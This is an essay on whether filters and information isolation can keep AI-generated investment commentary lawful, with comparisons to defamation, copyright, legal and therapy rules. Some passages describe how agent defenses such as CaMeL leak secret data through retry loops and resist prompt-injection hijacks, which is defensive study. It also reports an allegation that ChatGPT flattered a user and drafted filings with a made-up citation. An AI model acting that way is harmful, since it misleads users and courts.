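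Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw that makes it give tailored advice, undetected, to everyone who mentions retirement. Suppose also that 1% of messages go to such people and that the system makes no other mistakes. The average violation rate is still 0.1%, so the expected number in 5,000 messages is still five. But there is now a 90% chance of no violations and a 10% chance of about 50.

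The chance of at least one violation has fallen from 99.3% to about 10%, which helps the operator under a strict rule. But if the flaw exists, the operator has given about 50 people the same kind of advice for the same reason. That looks more like a regular practice than five unrelated slips would, so the operator is worse off under the "in the business" test.

Errors that share a cause are also harder to estimate from a test. This system would get a perfect score on a test with no questions about retirement, however many messages the test included. Adding a few such questions would expose the flaw, and the operator could then prevent all 50 future violations with one fix. Operators should therefore draw a random sample and also choose test cases that cover different kinds of readers and questions.

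### Who pays for a false alarm?

The 19,800 false alarms in the example are lawful messages that the filter keeps from being received. A private publisher is free to withhold such messages, because the First Amendment restricts the government and doesn't require anyone to publish their own articles. The publisher may lose subscribers, but it can decide whether the extra caution is worth losing them.

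A filter required by the government would be different. In *Lowe*, the U.S. Supreme Court drew on two of its earlier decisions about prior restraints, which are government limits on speech before publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court struck down a state law that allowed them and said that preventing them was the chief purpose of the guarantee of a free press. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), it struck down a city's ban on distributing literature without a permit and made clear that the same freedom covers pamphlets and leaflets. The Illinois report that Congress had before it in 1940 concluded that regulation of published investment advice would probably have to be limited to punishing fraud and other specific unlawful acts.

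A law that made every financial publisher run a filter would block text before anyone read it. In this example, the filter would block about 40 lawful messages for every unlawful one it missed. The government could reply that the law targets only tailored advice, which Justice White thought it could regulate as the practice of a profession. That reply doesn't cover the false alarms, which are impersonal messages blocked by mistake. The government's reply would be stronger if the law applied only to registered firms and let each firm choose its own safeguards, as the "reasonably designed" standard does.

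Heavy penalties for misses could have a similar effect without requiring a filter. Suppose a publisher faces a $10,000 fine for each piece of tailored advice it releases, and loses $5 in sales for each lawful article it blocks. It would save money by blocking any article with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being tailored. Readers would also lose access to the lawful articles it blocked, but the publisher has no financial reason to consider that.

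### What a filter proves after a violation

An operator accused of a violation will probably present its filter as evidence of care, and there is some legal support for this. A provision in the U.S. Code protects people at advisory firms against the charge that they failed to supervise someone who broke the law. As Lundy and DeLange (2018) quote it, nobody "shall be deemed to have failed reasonably to supervise" if the firm had a system for applying procedures that would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation "insofar as practicable". The supervisor must also have done their own job reasonably. The law firm Paul Hastings describes a similar defence for brokers.

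The phrase "insofar as practicable" allows for some honest mistakes. But the defence concerns a violation by "such other person", and a language model isn't obviously a person. A regulator could treat the model's message as the firm's own conduct, in which case the defence might not apply. The defence also doesn't settle whether an unregistered publisher is an adviser.

The same filter can be evidence that the operator knew about a problem. FINRA (2026) reports two settlements from April 2026 that illustrate this with human brokers. J.P. Morgan Securities paid a $3.25 million fine after failing to act reasonably on thousands of alerts about one broker's customers. A broker at Great Point Capital sent over a thousand misleading e-mails about private investments. According to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails*, the firm's system flagged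 130 of them, and its staff marked all 130 as compliant. Neither firm admitted the findings.

The alerts weakened both firms' positions by showing that the warning signs had been available. Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* draws the same lesson, that "automation isn't assurance", from a 2025 case against another broker, Velocity Clearing.

Improving a filter after a failure can still help. The SEC (2025) charged BMO Capital Markets with failing to supervise employees who sold bonds using misleading information, and BMO agreed to pay more than $40 million. The SEC noted in its order that the firm had since improved the word lists it used to monitor messages, according to InvestmentNews' *BMO Capital Markets to pay $40M in SEC settlement*.

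The filter on an autonomous generator would leave an especially detailed record. In the million-message example, its log contains 9,500 blocked pieces of tailored advice. The operator can cite them as proof that the filter works, but they also prove that the generator keeps writing tailored advice. If the operator has measured the filter's 95% catch rate, it can also work out that about 500 more pieces got through, so it could hardly claim to be surprised when a regulator finds one.

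Finding those 500 is harder than estimating their number. A random check of 100 released messages, as many as Wilson-Davis's president read in a sitting, would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. The operator would have to check about 5,800 for a 95% chance. Searching for released messages that resemble the blocked ones would probably find some sooner, because the same flaw tends to produce both.

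## Can the category be kept by limiting what the generator knows and does?

Information isolation keeps readers' data from the generator, so the generator can't base its advice on anyone's account. A filter, by contrast, has to detect tailored advice after the generator has written it.

Isolation guarantees only one of the facts the U.S. Supreme Court relied on in *Lowe*, but an operator can make the others design rules too.

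| Design rule | Legal fact it secures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's inputs include no reader's data | The advice isn't attuned to any client's portfolio or needs | A list of the data sources it can reach |
| Every subscriber gets the same text | The publication has a general circulation | Delivery logs |
| Issues come out on a fixed schedule | The operator doesn't time them to market events | Release times |
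| The operator holds no stake in the companies it covers and takes no money from them | The commentary is disinterested | Trading and payment records |
| The operator can't trade in subscribers' accounts | It has no authority over their money | Contracts and account permissions |
| Nobody discusses a subscriber's own investments with them | There are no individualized interactions | Support and chat logs |
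| The operator sells no personal advice alongside the newsletter | The newsletter isn't part of a personalized service | A list of everything the company sells |

None of these rules limits which securities the newsletter may recommend. An operator can check most of them without reading an article.

Some of the rules are stricter than what the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York required of Seeking Alpha. A publisher could follow that ruling and relax the rules on schedules and identical delivery, but it would then depend on one trial court's reading of *Lowe*.

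An isolated generator can still write for a typical reader. In testimony that the Supreme Court quoted, a questioner called investment trusts impersonal even if their managers considered "what would be best for a cross-section of the American public". By the same reasoning, an operator should be able to instruct its generator to write for cautious savers, as long as it gives the generator no information about the actual subscribers.

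### A formal definition

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced *noninterference*. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if nothing it does can affect the outputs the other part sees. The theory has helped verify military systems that handle information at several levels of secrecy.

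For a publisher, let *m* be everything the generator may use, such as prices, news and a trading rule. Let *r* be the data about a reader, and *y* the output. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the definition concerns probabilities. The system is isolated if, for every *m*, every output *y* and every two readers' data *r* and *r′*,

P(*y* | *m*, *r*) = P(*y* | *m*, *r′*).

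In words, with the market data held fixed, changing the reader's data must not change the probability of any output. The total difference between two readers' outputs is

*D* = ½ Σ |P(*y* | *m*, *r*) − P(*y* | *m*, *r′*)|,

where the sum covers all possible outputs. If a generator recommends selling corn to one client in 60% of runs and to another in 30%, and otherwise recommends holding it, *D* is 0.3. Under isolation it is zero.

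The output *y* must include the release time and recipients as well as the text. Otherwise an operator could write one generic article, send it only to clients who own too much corn, and still satisfy the definition.

Isolation is a relation between runs of the system, so no single text can violate it. A text-only filter can't enforce isolation for the same reason that it can't tell two identical faxes apart.

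### Keeping the data away

The surest method is to split the system into two programs. One has the prices, the news and the generator, and writes the article. The other has the mailing list and sends the article to everyone on it. Data moves only from the writing program to the mailing program, so the generator cannot look up a subscriber's age. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, recommends "isolation-by-construction", in which the interfaces between components keep different kinds of input apart.

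Telling a model to ignore a client's file is a poor substitute for withholding it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that private data merely present in a model's prompt can affect its routine outputs in ways that a judge reading the text mostly misses.

Sometimes an operator can't separate everything. The same AI agent might write the newsletter in the morning and answer billing questions in the afternoon, when it needs subscribers' records. *Information-flow control* deals with this by labeling data and restricting where labeled data can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that does this for agents. Applied to a newsletter, it would work roughly as follows:

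1. The operator labels subscribers' records secret and market prices public.
2. If the agent puts both into one prompt, the model's whole response becomes secret, because nobody can tell exactly which input affected which words.
3. Before the agent publishes anything, a separate program checks the label and refuses if it is secret.

One secret record could quickly make everything the agent writes secret. FIDES avoids this by storing the record in a variable, so the main model sees only the variable's name. A second model, which can't take any actions, may read the contents and return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no.

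FIDES offers a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It restricts the direct copying of secret data but doesn't fully prevent an agent from using that data to decide what to do. An agent might check whether a client holds corn and, if so, send them a ready-made article that recommends selling, without copying anything from the account. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because an agent that had read anything secret could take almost no public actions. That restriction would make a personal assistant nearly useless, but a publisher can accept it because a newsletter generator doesn't need to read subscribers' records.

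*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference that also covers decisions, even for agents that write and run their own code. In this system, once a program makes a choice based on secret data, everything it does as a result also counts as secret.

Tracking choices is easy to get wrong, because information can also travel through a step that a program skips. Suppose a program plans to send a client an article on corn but cancels it if the client's account holds no corn. When the account does hold corn, the program skips the cancellation, and a tracker that labels only the steps taken will treat the decision to send the article as public. Garby and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in CaMeL, a well-known defense for agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as having one model write the agent's plan as a program and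 a separate model process untrusted data.

CaMeL also ran its tracker inside a retry loop that the tracker didn't cover. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on secret data, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about that data, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. A filter can create the same problem if it compares drafts with a client's file and the system redrafts until one passes. The file then affects which draft the client gets, even though the generator never reads it. An isolated publisher therefore has to keep reader data away from its filter as well as its generator.

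The guarantee in *The LLMbda Calculus* is also incomplete, because secret data may still affect whether a run finishes. Garby and colleagues prove that *D* is then at most the average share of runs that never finish. If 1% of runs never finish for one reader and 3% for another, *D* is at most 0.02.

Tracking can make an agent less useful. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on a set of banking tasks. The agent that Garby and colleagues built did about as well as CaMeL does without those checks, and it always enforced its own rules. It also resisted all but two of 1,296 attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in its data. A newsletter publisher can avoid most of this loss of usefulness by using two separate programs.

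### Swapping the readers

An operator should test the isolation too, because a forgotten log file or search tool can let reader data back in. A *profile-swap test* checks whether different readers get different outputs:

1. Freeze the prices, news, instructions, model version and clock.
2. Write pairs of reader profiles that would call for different advice. One might be a retiree with $15,000 and five corn contracts, the other a 30-year-old with $500,000 and none.
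3. Enter each profile everywhere the company stores real reader data, including the customer database, saved chats and location settings.
4. Run the whole system once for each profile, including any filter and redrafting.
5. Compare the texts, the release times and who receives them.

The comparison is simplest with fixed sampling, where both runs use the same seed (the starting number for the model's random choices). The same seed may not be enough, because servers process requests in batches and a model's output can depend on which other requests share the batch (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

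Engineers can remove this effect, but doing so slows the system. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, but its method reduced the amount of text the system could process by about 61.5%. Another team later cut the loss to about 34%. That is still a large loss for a live service, but a publisher needs this mode only during the test.

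Suppose the operator runs 300 independent pairs and no output changes. If swapping the profiles changed the output in 1% of such pairs, the chance of seeing no change in 300 would be

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%.

The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of dependence is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer. It puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* when an event never occurs in *n* trials.

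*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives this rule, warns that seeing no events doesn't prove there is no effect, and advises asking how thorough the search was. In a profile-swap test, the 1% limit applies only to the profiles and market conditions that the operator sampled. For example, running the same two profiles 300 times would reveal nothing about a reader with debts.

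A limit of 1% is also weak for a large publisher, because it allows up to 10,000 affected messages in a million. Lowering the limit to 0.05%, the share of released messages that were misses in the earlier million-message example, would take about 6,000 pairs. The test is good at finding leaks, but a design that gives the generator no route to the data is the strongest evidence of isolation.

### When the outputs are random

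A live system usually samples its outputs randomly, so two outputs can differ for reasons unrelated to the reader. Suppose a generator recommends selling corn in 60% of runs and holding it in 40%, whoever the reader is. Two runs will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, even though the generator is isolated from all information about the reader.

The operator therefore has to compare distributions of outputs. It might run each profile 200 times and find that the generator recommends selling in 130 runs for the retiree and 90 for the 30-year-old. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the operator can repeatedly shuffle all 400 results and split them into two groups of 200. A gap of 40 or more would appear less than once in 5,000 shuffles, so the profile almost certainly affects the recommendation. But 200 runs per profile would usually miss a difference of only two percentage points.

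Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to check whether companies serve the language model they advertise. It compares whole texts by how often they have the same word or word fragment in the same position. In simulations with about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, it typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time.

The operator should compare both the recommended trades, because they matter most legally, and the full texts, because any difference reveals a leak. Two profiles might produce the same recommendations in different styles, or almost identical articles with one crucial difference, such as "buy" instead of "sell". Gao and colleagues point out that a coarse measure can miss real differences. If the operator tests 20 pairs of profiles at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one false alarm even if the system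 is isolated, and it can repeat any suspicious comparison with new runs.

Comparing a few answers would be unreliable. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) collected 100 responses to investor questionnaires from models for each assigned profile. Without an assigned profile, the models' answers often varied from one prompt to the next.

### How reader data gets back in

Personal information is hardest to keep from the generator when the reader includes it in a question. "I'm 63 and all my savings are in Acme. Should I sell?" contains enough to tailor the answer, even if the chatbot has no access to the customer's file. The operator could have readers choose a company from a list, or have a separate model extract the company's name. The generator would then receive only "Acme" and write a general analysis, which the publisher could post for everyone. This would disappoint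 some readers, who wanted to know what to do with their own savings.

Strictly, even letting the reader choose a company breaks the definition, because a reader who chooses Acme gets a different article from one who chooses another company. Pure isolation is stricter than the CFTC's rule, which lets a website visitor choose between agricultural and financial futures. An operator can openly allow such choices by including them in *m* with the prices and requiring that nothing else about the reader affect the output.

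Limiting the amount of information in a choice isn't enough to make it safe. Choosing one of 1,024 companies as a topic gives the generator ten bits of information (2^10 = 1,024), and so does choosing one of 1,024 investor profiles, but only the profile reveals the reader's circumstances. Someone who understands the rule therefore has to approve the list of options.

Memory can also leak information to the generator, because many assistants save facts from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieved many stored facts even when the new question was unrelated to earlier topics. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted memories by area of life before giving them to the model. Their best method reduced the influence of memories on unrelated answers by only 8.8%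 on average, so switching memory off is much safer than organizing it.

Users can't always see what an assistant has stored. In one *FORGETMENOT* (2026) test, Gemini and Copilot displayed no stored attributes in their memory settings, but disclosed about one in six of the user's attributes when asked in general terms for information about the user. An operator that buys an assistant from another company therefore can't take an empty memory page as proof of isolation.

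An assistant told not to mention what it remembers can still use it. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated users talking to support agents over several sessions. Agents with memory gave better replies but also revealed more personal attributes. Telling the agents not to state or presuppose those attributes reduced the exposure to about the level without memory, while preserving most of the improvement in quality. This is good for privacy, but it would be the wrong fix under the CFTC's rule because the better replies presumably still depended on the stored facts.

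Browsing tools can also reveal information about the reader to the generator. A search engine may return different results depending on the reader's location, and a browser logged in to the reader's accounts may open a page listing their shares. To avoid this, the operator can run searches from its own server, without logging in to any reader's account, and save the results as part of the market data.

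Isolating the generator also doesn't make its commentary disinterested. A generator with no information about its readers can still promote a stock its owner wants to sell. The Supreme Court noted in *Lowe* that scalping is most dangerous in a publication with a large circulation, and that general fraud laws still apply to publishers outside the Act.

An operator can check for this conflict with a similar swap test, changing the publisher's holdings and seeing whether the recommendations change. Passing this test wouldn't be enough, because an owner who knows tomorrow's recommendation can buy the stock today without influencing the generator. The design rule therefore has to restrict the owner's trading as well as the generator's inputs.

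### Three ways to run the service

An operator has three main choices under US securities law. It can run an isolated publisher, register as an adviser, or offer an open chatbot and rely on a filter to block tailored advice.

| | Isolated publisher | Registered adviser | Open chatbot with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What readers get | The same commentary as everyone else | Advice for their own circumstances | Answers to most questions |
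| Legal basis | The publisher's exclusion | Registration | A claim that the replies stay impersonal |
| Main cost | No personal answers | Compliance, records and client questionnaires | Lawful replies blocked, and constant checks for misses |
| If one tailored reply gets out | A design fault to find and fix | Normal service, if the advice is sound | Evidence of unregistered advising |
| Effect of growth | Little extra legal risk | Fixed costs spread over more clients | More misses |

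The isolated publisher is cheap to run but can't give the personal answers many people want from a chatbot. Registration allows those answers but requires the firm to learn enough about its clients to advise them well. Much of the cost of registration is fixed, which favors large firms. If compliance cost $300,000 a year, for example, that would be $300 per client for a firm with 1,000 clients and $3 per client for a firm with 100,000.

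The open chatbot may be the cheapest to launch, but its main drawback is legal risk, which grows with use. Price (2023) reports in *No Advisory Contract, No Class Action, Seeking Alpha Says* that subscribers sued Seeking Alpha, accusing it of improperly collecting $40 million a year. Seeking Alpha won, but the operator of a chatbot that gives private, tailored replies would have a weaker defense. Such cases can also reach individuals. According to Cahill, the SEC's order against Weiss Research covered its owner and one of its principal editors.

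A business that mainly sells commentary should choose isolation, and one whose customers want help with their own savings should register. The open chatbot makes most sense for a service that rarely gets investment questions and loses little by refusing to answer them. A company could offer both commentary and personal advice, but it would have to keep the two businesses separate for the newsletter to stay within the exclusion.

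### What a filter still adds

A filter is still useful to an isolated publisher because some legal problems are in the wording, such as telling a British reader that a fund is right for them. The Supreme Court said that the US exclusion doesn't cover advertised lists of stocks "that are sure to go up", so the filter should check the advertising too. It can also check that any performance figures carry the required warnings.

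A word-list filter can also help detect broken isolation. The operator can plant an invented subscriber in its database, with an unusual name and 7,413 shares in one company, and search every article for those details. A match would show that reader data had reached the generator. The search wouldn't catch a leak that changed the advice without copying any details, so the operator would still need the profile-swap test.

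False alarms do less harm to an isolated publisher, because it can redraft a blocked article with little risk of making the problem worse. The generator has never had account data, so it can't tailor a draft to that data no matter how many drafts it writes.

A registered adviser can give its filter the client's file. The filter can then block a message telling a client to sell five corn contracts when the client owns three, or a risky recommendation to someone who has asked for safe investments. It can also catch promises of guaranteed returns. If the filter misses one of these messages, the firm could still harm the client and breach its duties as an adviser, but it wouldn't become an unregistered adviser.

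## Do filters do better with copyright, defamation and professional advice?

Social networks and video sites filter for other functional categories on a far larger scale than any investment publisher. Whether a statement is defamatory depends on what it conveys to readers about someone, and a film clip may be lawful in a review but infringe copyright elsewhere. In both fields, a filter can often compare new material with a *reference item*, such as a statement that a court has already ruled on or a recording supplied by its owner, but there is rarely such an item for tailored advice.

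### Defamation after a court has ruled

In April 2016, a Facebook user shared a news article about the Austrian Greens' policy on refugees and added a comment about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the party in parliament. Austrian courts found the comment defamatory. A Vienna court ordered Facebook to stop showing her photograph with the same assertions or words of equivalent meaning. An appeal court limited the ban on equivalent wording to posts that someone had brought to Facebook's attention, and Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether an order could go further.

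EU law forbids governments to make *hosts* (companies that store other people's posts) monitor everything they store, but it allows monitoring duties in a specific case. In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the Court of Justice held that an order to remove a defamatory post may cover identical copies, whoever posts them, and reworded versions. It reasoned that a defamatory statement is illegal because of its message, not because of "certain terms combined in a certain way". If an order covered only the exact words, people could evade it with tiny changes, and the victim might have to sue again each time.

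The Court then limited this duty so that software could carry it out:

1. A court examines a statement and finds it illegal.
2. The court's order lists specific elements, such as the victim's name, the circumstances of the original violation and the content that counts as equivalent.
3. The host looks for posts that contain those elements and convey essentially the same message.
4. The host doesn't have to act on a post if the new wording would require it to make an "independent assessment".

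The Court considered this burden acceptable because the host could use automated search tools. A judge decides what is defamatory, and the filter only has to recognize repetitions.

Suppose a court has ruled that "Anna Berg stole party funds" is defamatory (Berg is an invented politician). Two kinds of filter might treat later posts as follows.

| Later post | Filter that looks for the exact words | Filter that compares meaning | Does the order cover it? |
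|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna Berg stole party funds." | Blocks | Blocks | Yes |
| "Berg helped herself to the party's money." | Passes | Probably blocks | Probably |
| "A court found it false that Anna Berg stole party funds." | Blocks | Should pass | No |
| "Guess who's been shopping with our donations again?" | Passes | Can't tell without context | Probably not |

Blocking the news report would be a false alarm, the kind of mistake that worried critics of the judgment. The free-speech group Article 19 objected that filters suit images of child abuse better than text, whose meaning can change with its context. Stanford CIS (2019), a center for internet law, pointed out that under the ruling courts seemingly can't make platforms have employees review and correct the filter's decisions, since that would be an independent assessment. A court could then order the filter that blocks the news report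 but not the human check that would restore it, though a platform could still add that check voluntarily.

Language models make the Court's distinction harder to apply. Given the whole discussion, a current model might well work out that the post about shopping refers to Berg. It's unclear whether that would be an automated search or an independent assessment, because the Court assumed that a host using automated tools doesn't have to make an independent assessment. If a model's judgment counts as a search, hosts' duties could grow as models improve, and would reach posts less and less like anything a judge has considered. A narrow reading seems safer, since the ruling makes the filter's job manageable.

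A ruling can also go out of date. If Berg were later convicted of the theft, the sentence about stolen funds could become true and lawful, but the filter would keep blocking it until someone changed the order.

This arrangement helps little when an autonomous generator invents an accusation, because no court has ruled on the new statement. A classifier could block every text that accuses a named person of a crime, but it would also block accurate reporting. To avoid that, the filter needs evidence about whether the accusation is true. Rules that protect companies storing other people's posts probably won't help the operator much either, because it is publishing its own system's text.

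### The same clip in a review and in a pirated film

YouTube's main copyright filter, Content ID, also works from reference items. Rights holders supply recordings, and the software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it applies the rights holder's choice, such as blocking the video or collecting its advertising revenue.

A match is good evidence of copying, but copying is often lawful. European law has exceptions for quotation, criticism, parody and pastiche (imitating another work's style). In the US, judges decide whether a copy is fair use partly by looking at its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

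Suppose a critic shows 20 seconds of a film to explain why the editing is bad, while another channel posts the whole film in 20-second pieces. The filter matches both to the film. Unlike the corn message, the critic's clip normally comes with evidence of its purpose, because the critic discusses it in the rest of the video. A model that processed the whole video could often recognize a review. It would have more trouble judging market effect, which depends on whether people watch the video instead of paying for the film. It also couldn't determine from the video whether the uploader had bought a licence.

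Poland challenged Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes large sharing platforms responsible for keeping infringing uploads off their sites. It argued that platforms would have to let algorithms block uploads before anyone saw them, and that some of the blocked copying would be lawful.

The Court of Justice upheld Article 17 in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that the Court accepted that platforms currently seem to have no real alternative to automatic filters. But the Court held that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content, and so could block lawful communications. The safeguards include users' right to upload parody and pastiche, according to SCL's *Court of Justice dismisses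 Polish Government's action against Article 17*.

The Court reconciled these points much as it had in the defamation case. Platforms don't have to block an upload if they would have to independently assess the content and the copyright exceptions to find it unlawful. In practice, a platform could automatically block complete copies of a film and leave short extracts up unless someone complains. Some infringing extracts would stay up, but so would most reviews and parodies.

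Both judgments let lawmakers and courts require filters for functional categories only where someone has already made most of the legal assessment. A rule requiring filters to block tailored investment advice would be very different, because the filter would have to classify each new message without such an assessment.

### What YouTube's dispute figures can show

YouTube's Content ID made about 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 4,454 rights holders used the system, but they accounted for more than 99% of all copyright actions on the site.

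| Content ID in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes resolved in the uploader's favor | 67.42%, or about 8.7 million |
| Claims that ended with the rights holder having to sue or give up | 10,698 |
| Resulting lawsuits | Fewer than 1% of those |

Uploaders disputed 0.51% of the filter's claims and won two-thirds of those disputes. These figures don't show whether the filter is usually right or usually wrong, because nobody checked the 99.49% of claims that went undisputed.

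If only the claims that uploaders successfully disputed were false, 0.35% of all claims were false. If undisputed claims were false as often as disputed ones, the figure would be 67%. Neither assumption is realistic. Uploaders are more likely to dispute a claim they think is false, but they may also let a false one stand because they don't understand the process or because the video earns almost nothing.

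Winning a dispute doesn't prove that the claim was false, either. Uploaders win when the claimant releases the claim or doesn't reply in time, according to an older edition of Google's *Transparency Report*. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* gives the time limit as 30 days. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* reasonably questions whether waiting 30 days for a claim to lapse is a result in the uploader's favor. A rights holder might also let a valid claim lapse because the video isn't worth the trouble.

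The dispute rate probably depends on how much the uploader loses from a claim, too. For more than 90% of Content ID claims, rights holders chose to leave the video online and collect revenue from it. When rights holders used YouTube's public web form to have a video removed, uploaders appealed 9.9% of the time, almost 20 times as often as they disputed Content ID claims. Part of that gap may be due to worse claims, since YouTube's reviewers thought more than 6% of the web-form requests falsely asserted ownership.

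In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of the Content ID claims made by hand and 0.54% of the automatic ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Rights holders may make claims by hand mainly when the software finds no clear match, so people may be getting the harder cases, and the difference doesn't show that software is more accurate.

Disputes also can't be used to measure how often Content ID misses videos it should catch, because users can only dispute claims it has made. Measuring both kinds of error requires uploading material whose correct treatment is already known. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this with several thousand private videos. Content ID flagged 45% of those it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have caught.

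The researchers chose the videos, so these aren't the error rates for YouTube as a whole, but they are still far higher than the dispute rate suggests. Bechtold and colleagues consider the matching technology advanced and mostly blame how YouTube runs the system. They attribute the false alarms to copyright trolls, who claim rights they don't have, and the imbalance in enforcement mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID. The major record labels use it more effectively than independent ones. The system also doesn't account for differences in copyright protection between countries.

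A filter can therefore match recordings well and still enforce the law badly, because a recording doesn't show who owns it. International Business Times UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026) reports that Media Nov Records had Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko" removed from YouTube. The company later withdrew its claim. The Bulgarian folk song is in the public domain, so anyone may record it, and two singers' versions of an old song can sound very similar without either having copied the other.

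The digital-rights group EFF argues that fair use has practically no effect on YouTube because of Content ID. The dispute figures don't prove that, since they don't record how many disputes were about fair use. But a company can collect the revenue from a lawful review without ever having to defend its claim in court, and this can hurt a critic who makes a living from videos even though the review stays online.

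### Legal help from a chatbot

Professional advice is much closer to the investment problem. "A signed settlement usually ends the case" is general legal information, while "Your settlement is invalid, and here is a motion to reopen your case" is legal advice. In most US states, only a lawyer may give legal advice.

An Illinois lawsuit alleges that a chatbot gave the second kind of help. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability-insurance claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts what the insurer alleges happened next. Her lawyer told her that she had signed away the right to reopen the claim. She uploaded her correspondence with him to ChatGPT and asked if she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT agreed that she had. She then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, one of which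 contained a made-up citation.

The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process and interfering with the settlement. The case was still pending in October.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice and can't have the knowledge or intent that some of these claims require. Nippon replies that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them, so here too a company's safeguards may become evidence against it.

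Dela Torre was free to write her own motion because the licensing rules exempt people who represent themselves. Kalish says an unlicensed friend who gave her the same help would clearly have broken those rules. The same document can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on who wrote it, and the text may not show who did.

But a filter has much more evidence here than it does with "Sell December corn". The lawyer's letters and the request for help are in the conversation, and a motion with Dela Torre's name and case number on it can't be general information. A language-model judge that sees the whole conversation should recognize individual legal help of this kind quite reliably. It would be less reliable when a user asks for a blank motion and fills it in, or writes one and asks the chatbot to make it clearer. An operator could test such cases with questions drawn from court rulings,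 as Escher and colleagues did when they audited chatbots for legal advice.

Even if a filter recognizes legal advice well, whether it should block that advice is a separate question. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers. Some of these people presumably can't afford a lawyer, so OpenAI's argument about access to justice has some force. A strict filter would leave them with only general explanations.

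According to Stanford Law School's article, whether a system provides legal information or practices law depends on its design, and neither accuracy nor disclaimers can change that. This seems right for services at either extreme. A website that shows everyone the same explanations and can't accept documents is unlikely to give individual advice. A service that invites users to upload their case files and then drafts motions for them is designed to give such advice, so an output filter that blocked it would block the product's main function. A general chatbot can both explain the law and advise individuals, so its operator still has to distinguish the two in each conversation.

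New York's proposed Senate Bill S7263 would make companies that own, operate or deploy a chatbot liable for damages if it gave a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unauthorized legal practice if a person gave it. The bill also covers some other licensed professions, but it doesn't cover companies that only license the underlying technology to chatbot companies. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, telling users that the chatbot isn't human would not prevent liability. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and has not passed.

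The Bloomberg Government commentary *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* argues that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorized practice begins. Courts already have to draw that line for people, so the bill didn't create the uncertainty. But a chatbot's filter would have to apply this uncertain distinction in every conversation. Because the chatbot's owner would pay damages only when the filter failed to block unauthorized advice, the cheapest policy would often be to block any legal question that mentions the user's own situation.

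### Support, therapy and treatment

Illinois has gone further with therapy, enacting a law in August 2025 that bans the use of AI to provide professional therapy or make therapeutic decisions (Mondaq, *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*). Without a licensed professional's involvement, AI may only do administrative work and provide "supplementary support", which excludes therapeutic communication with clients (Orrick, *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery*, 2025). Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

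The law's stated purpose includes respecting access to community and faith-based support, so legislators evidently didn't want to require a license for every comforting conversation. A friend, a priest or a therapist could ask, "What do you think made you so anxious yesterday?" Whether the question is therapy depends largely on the speaker's relationship to the listener and the purpose of the conversation.

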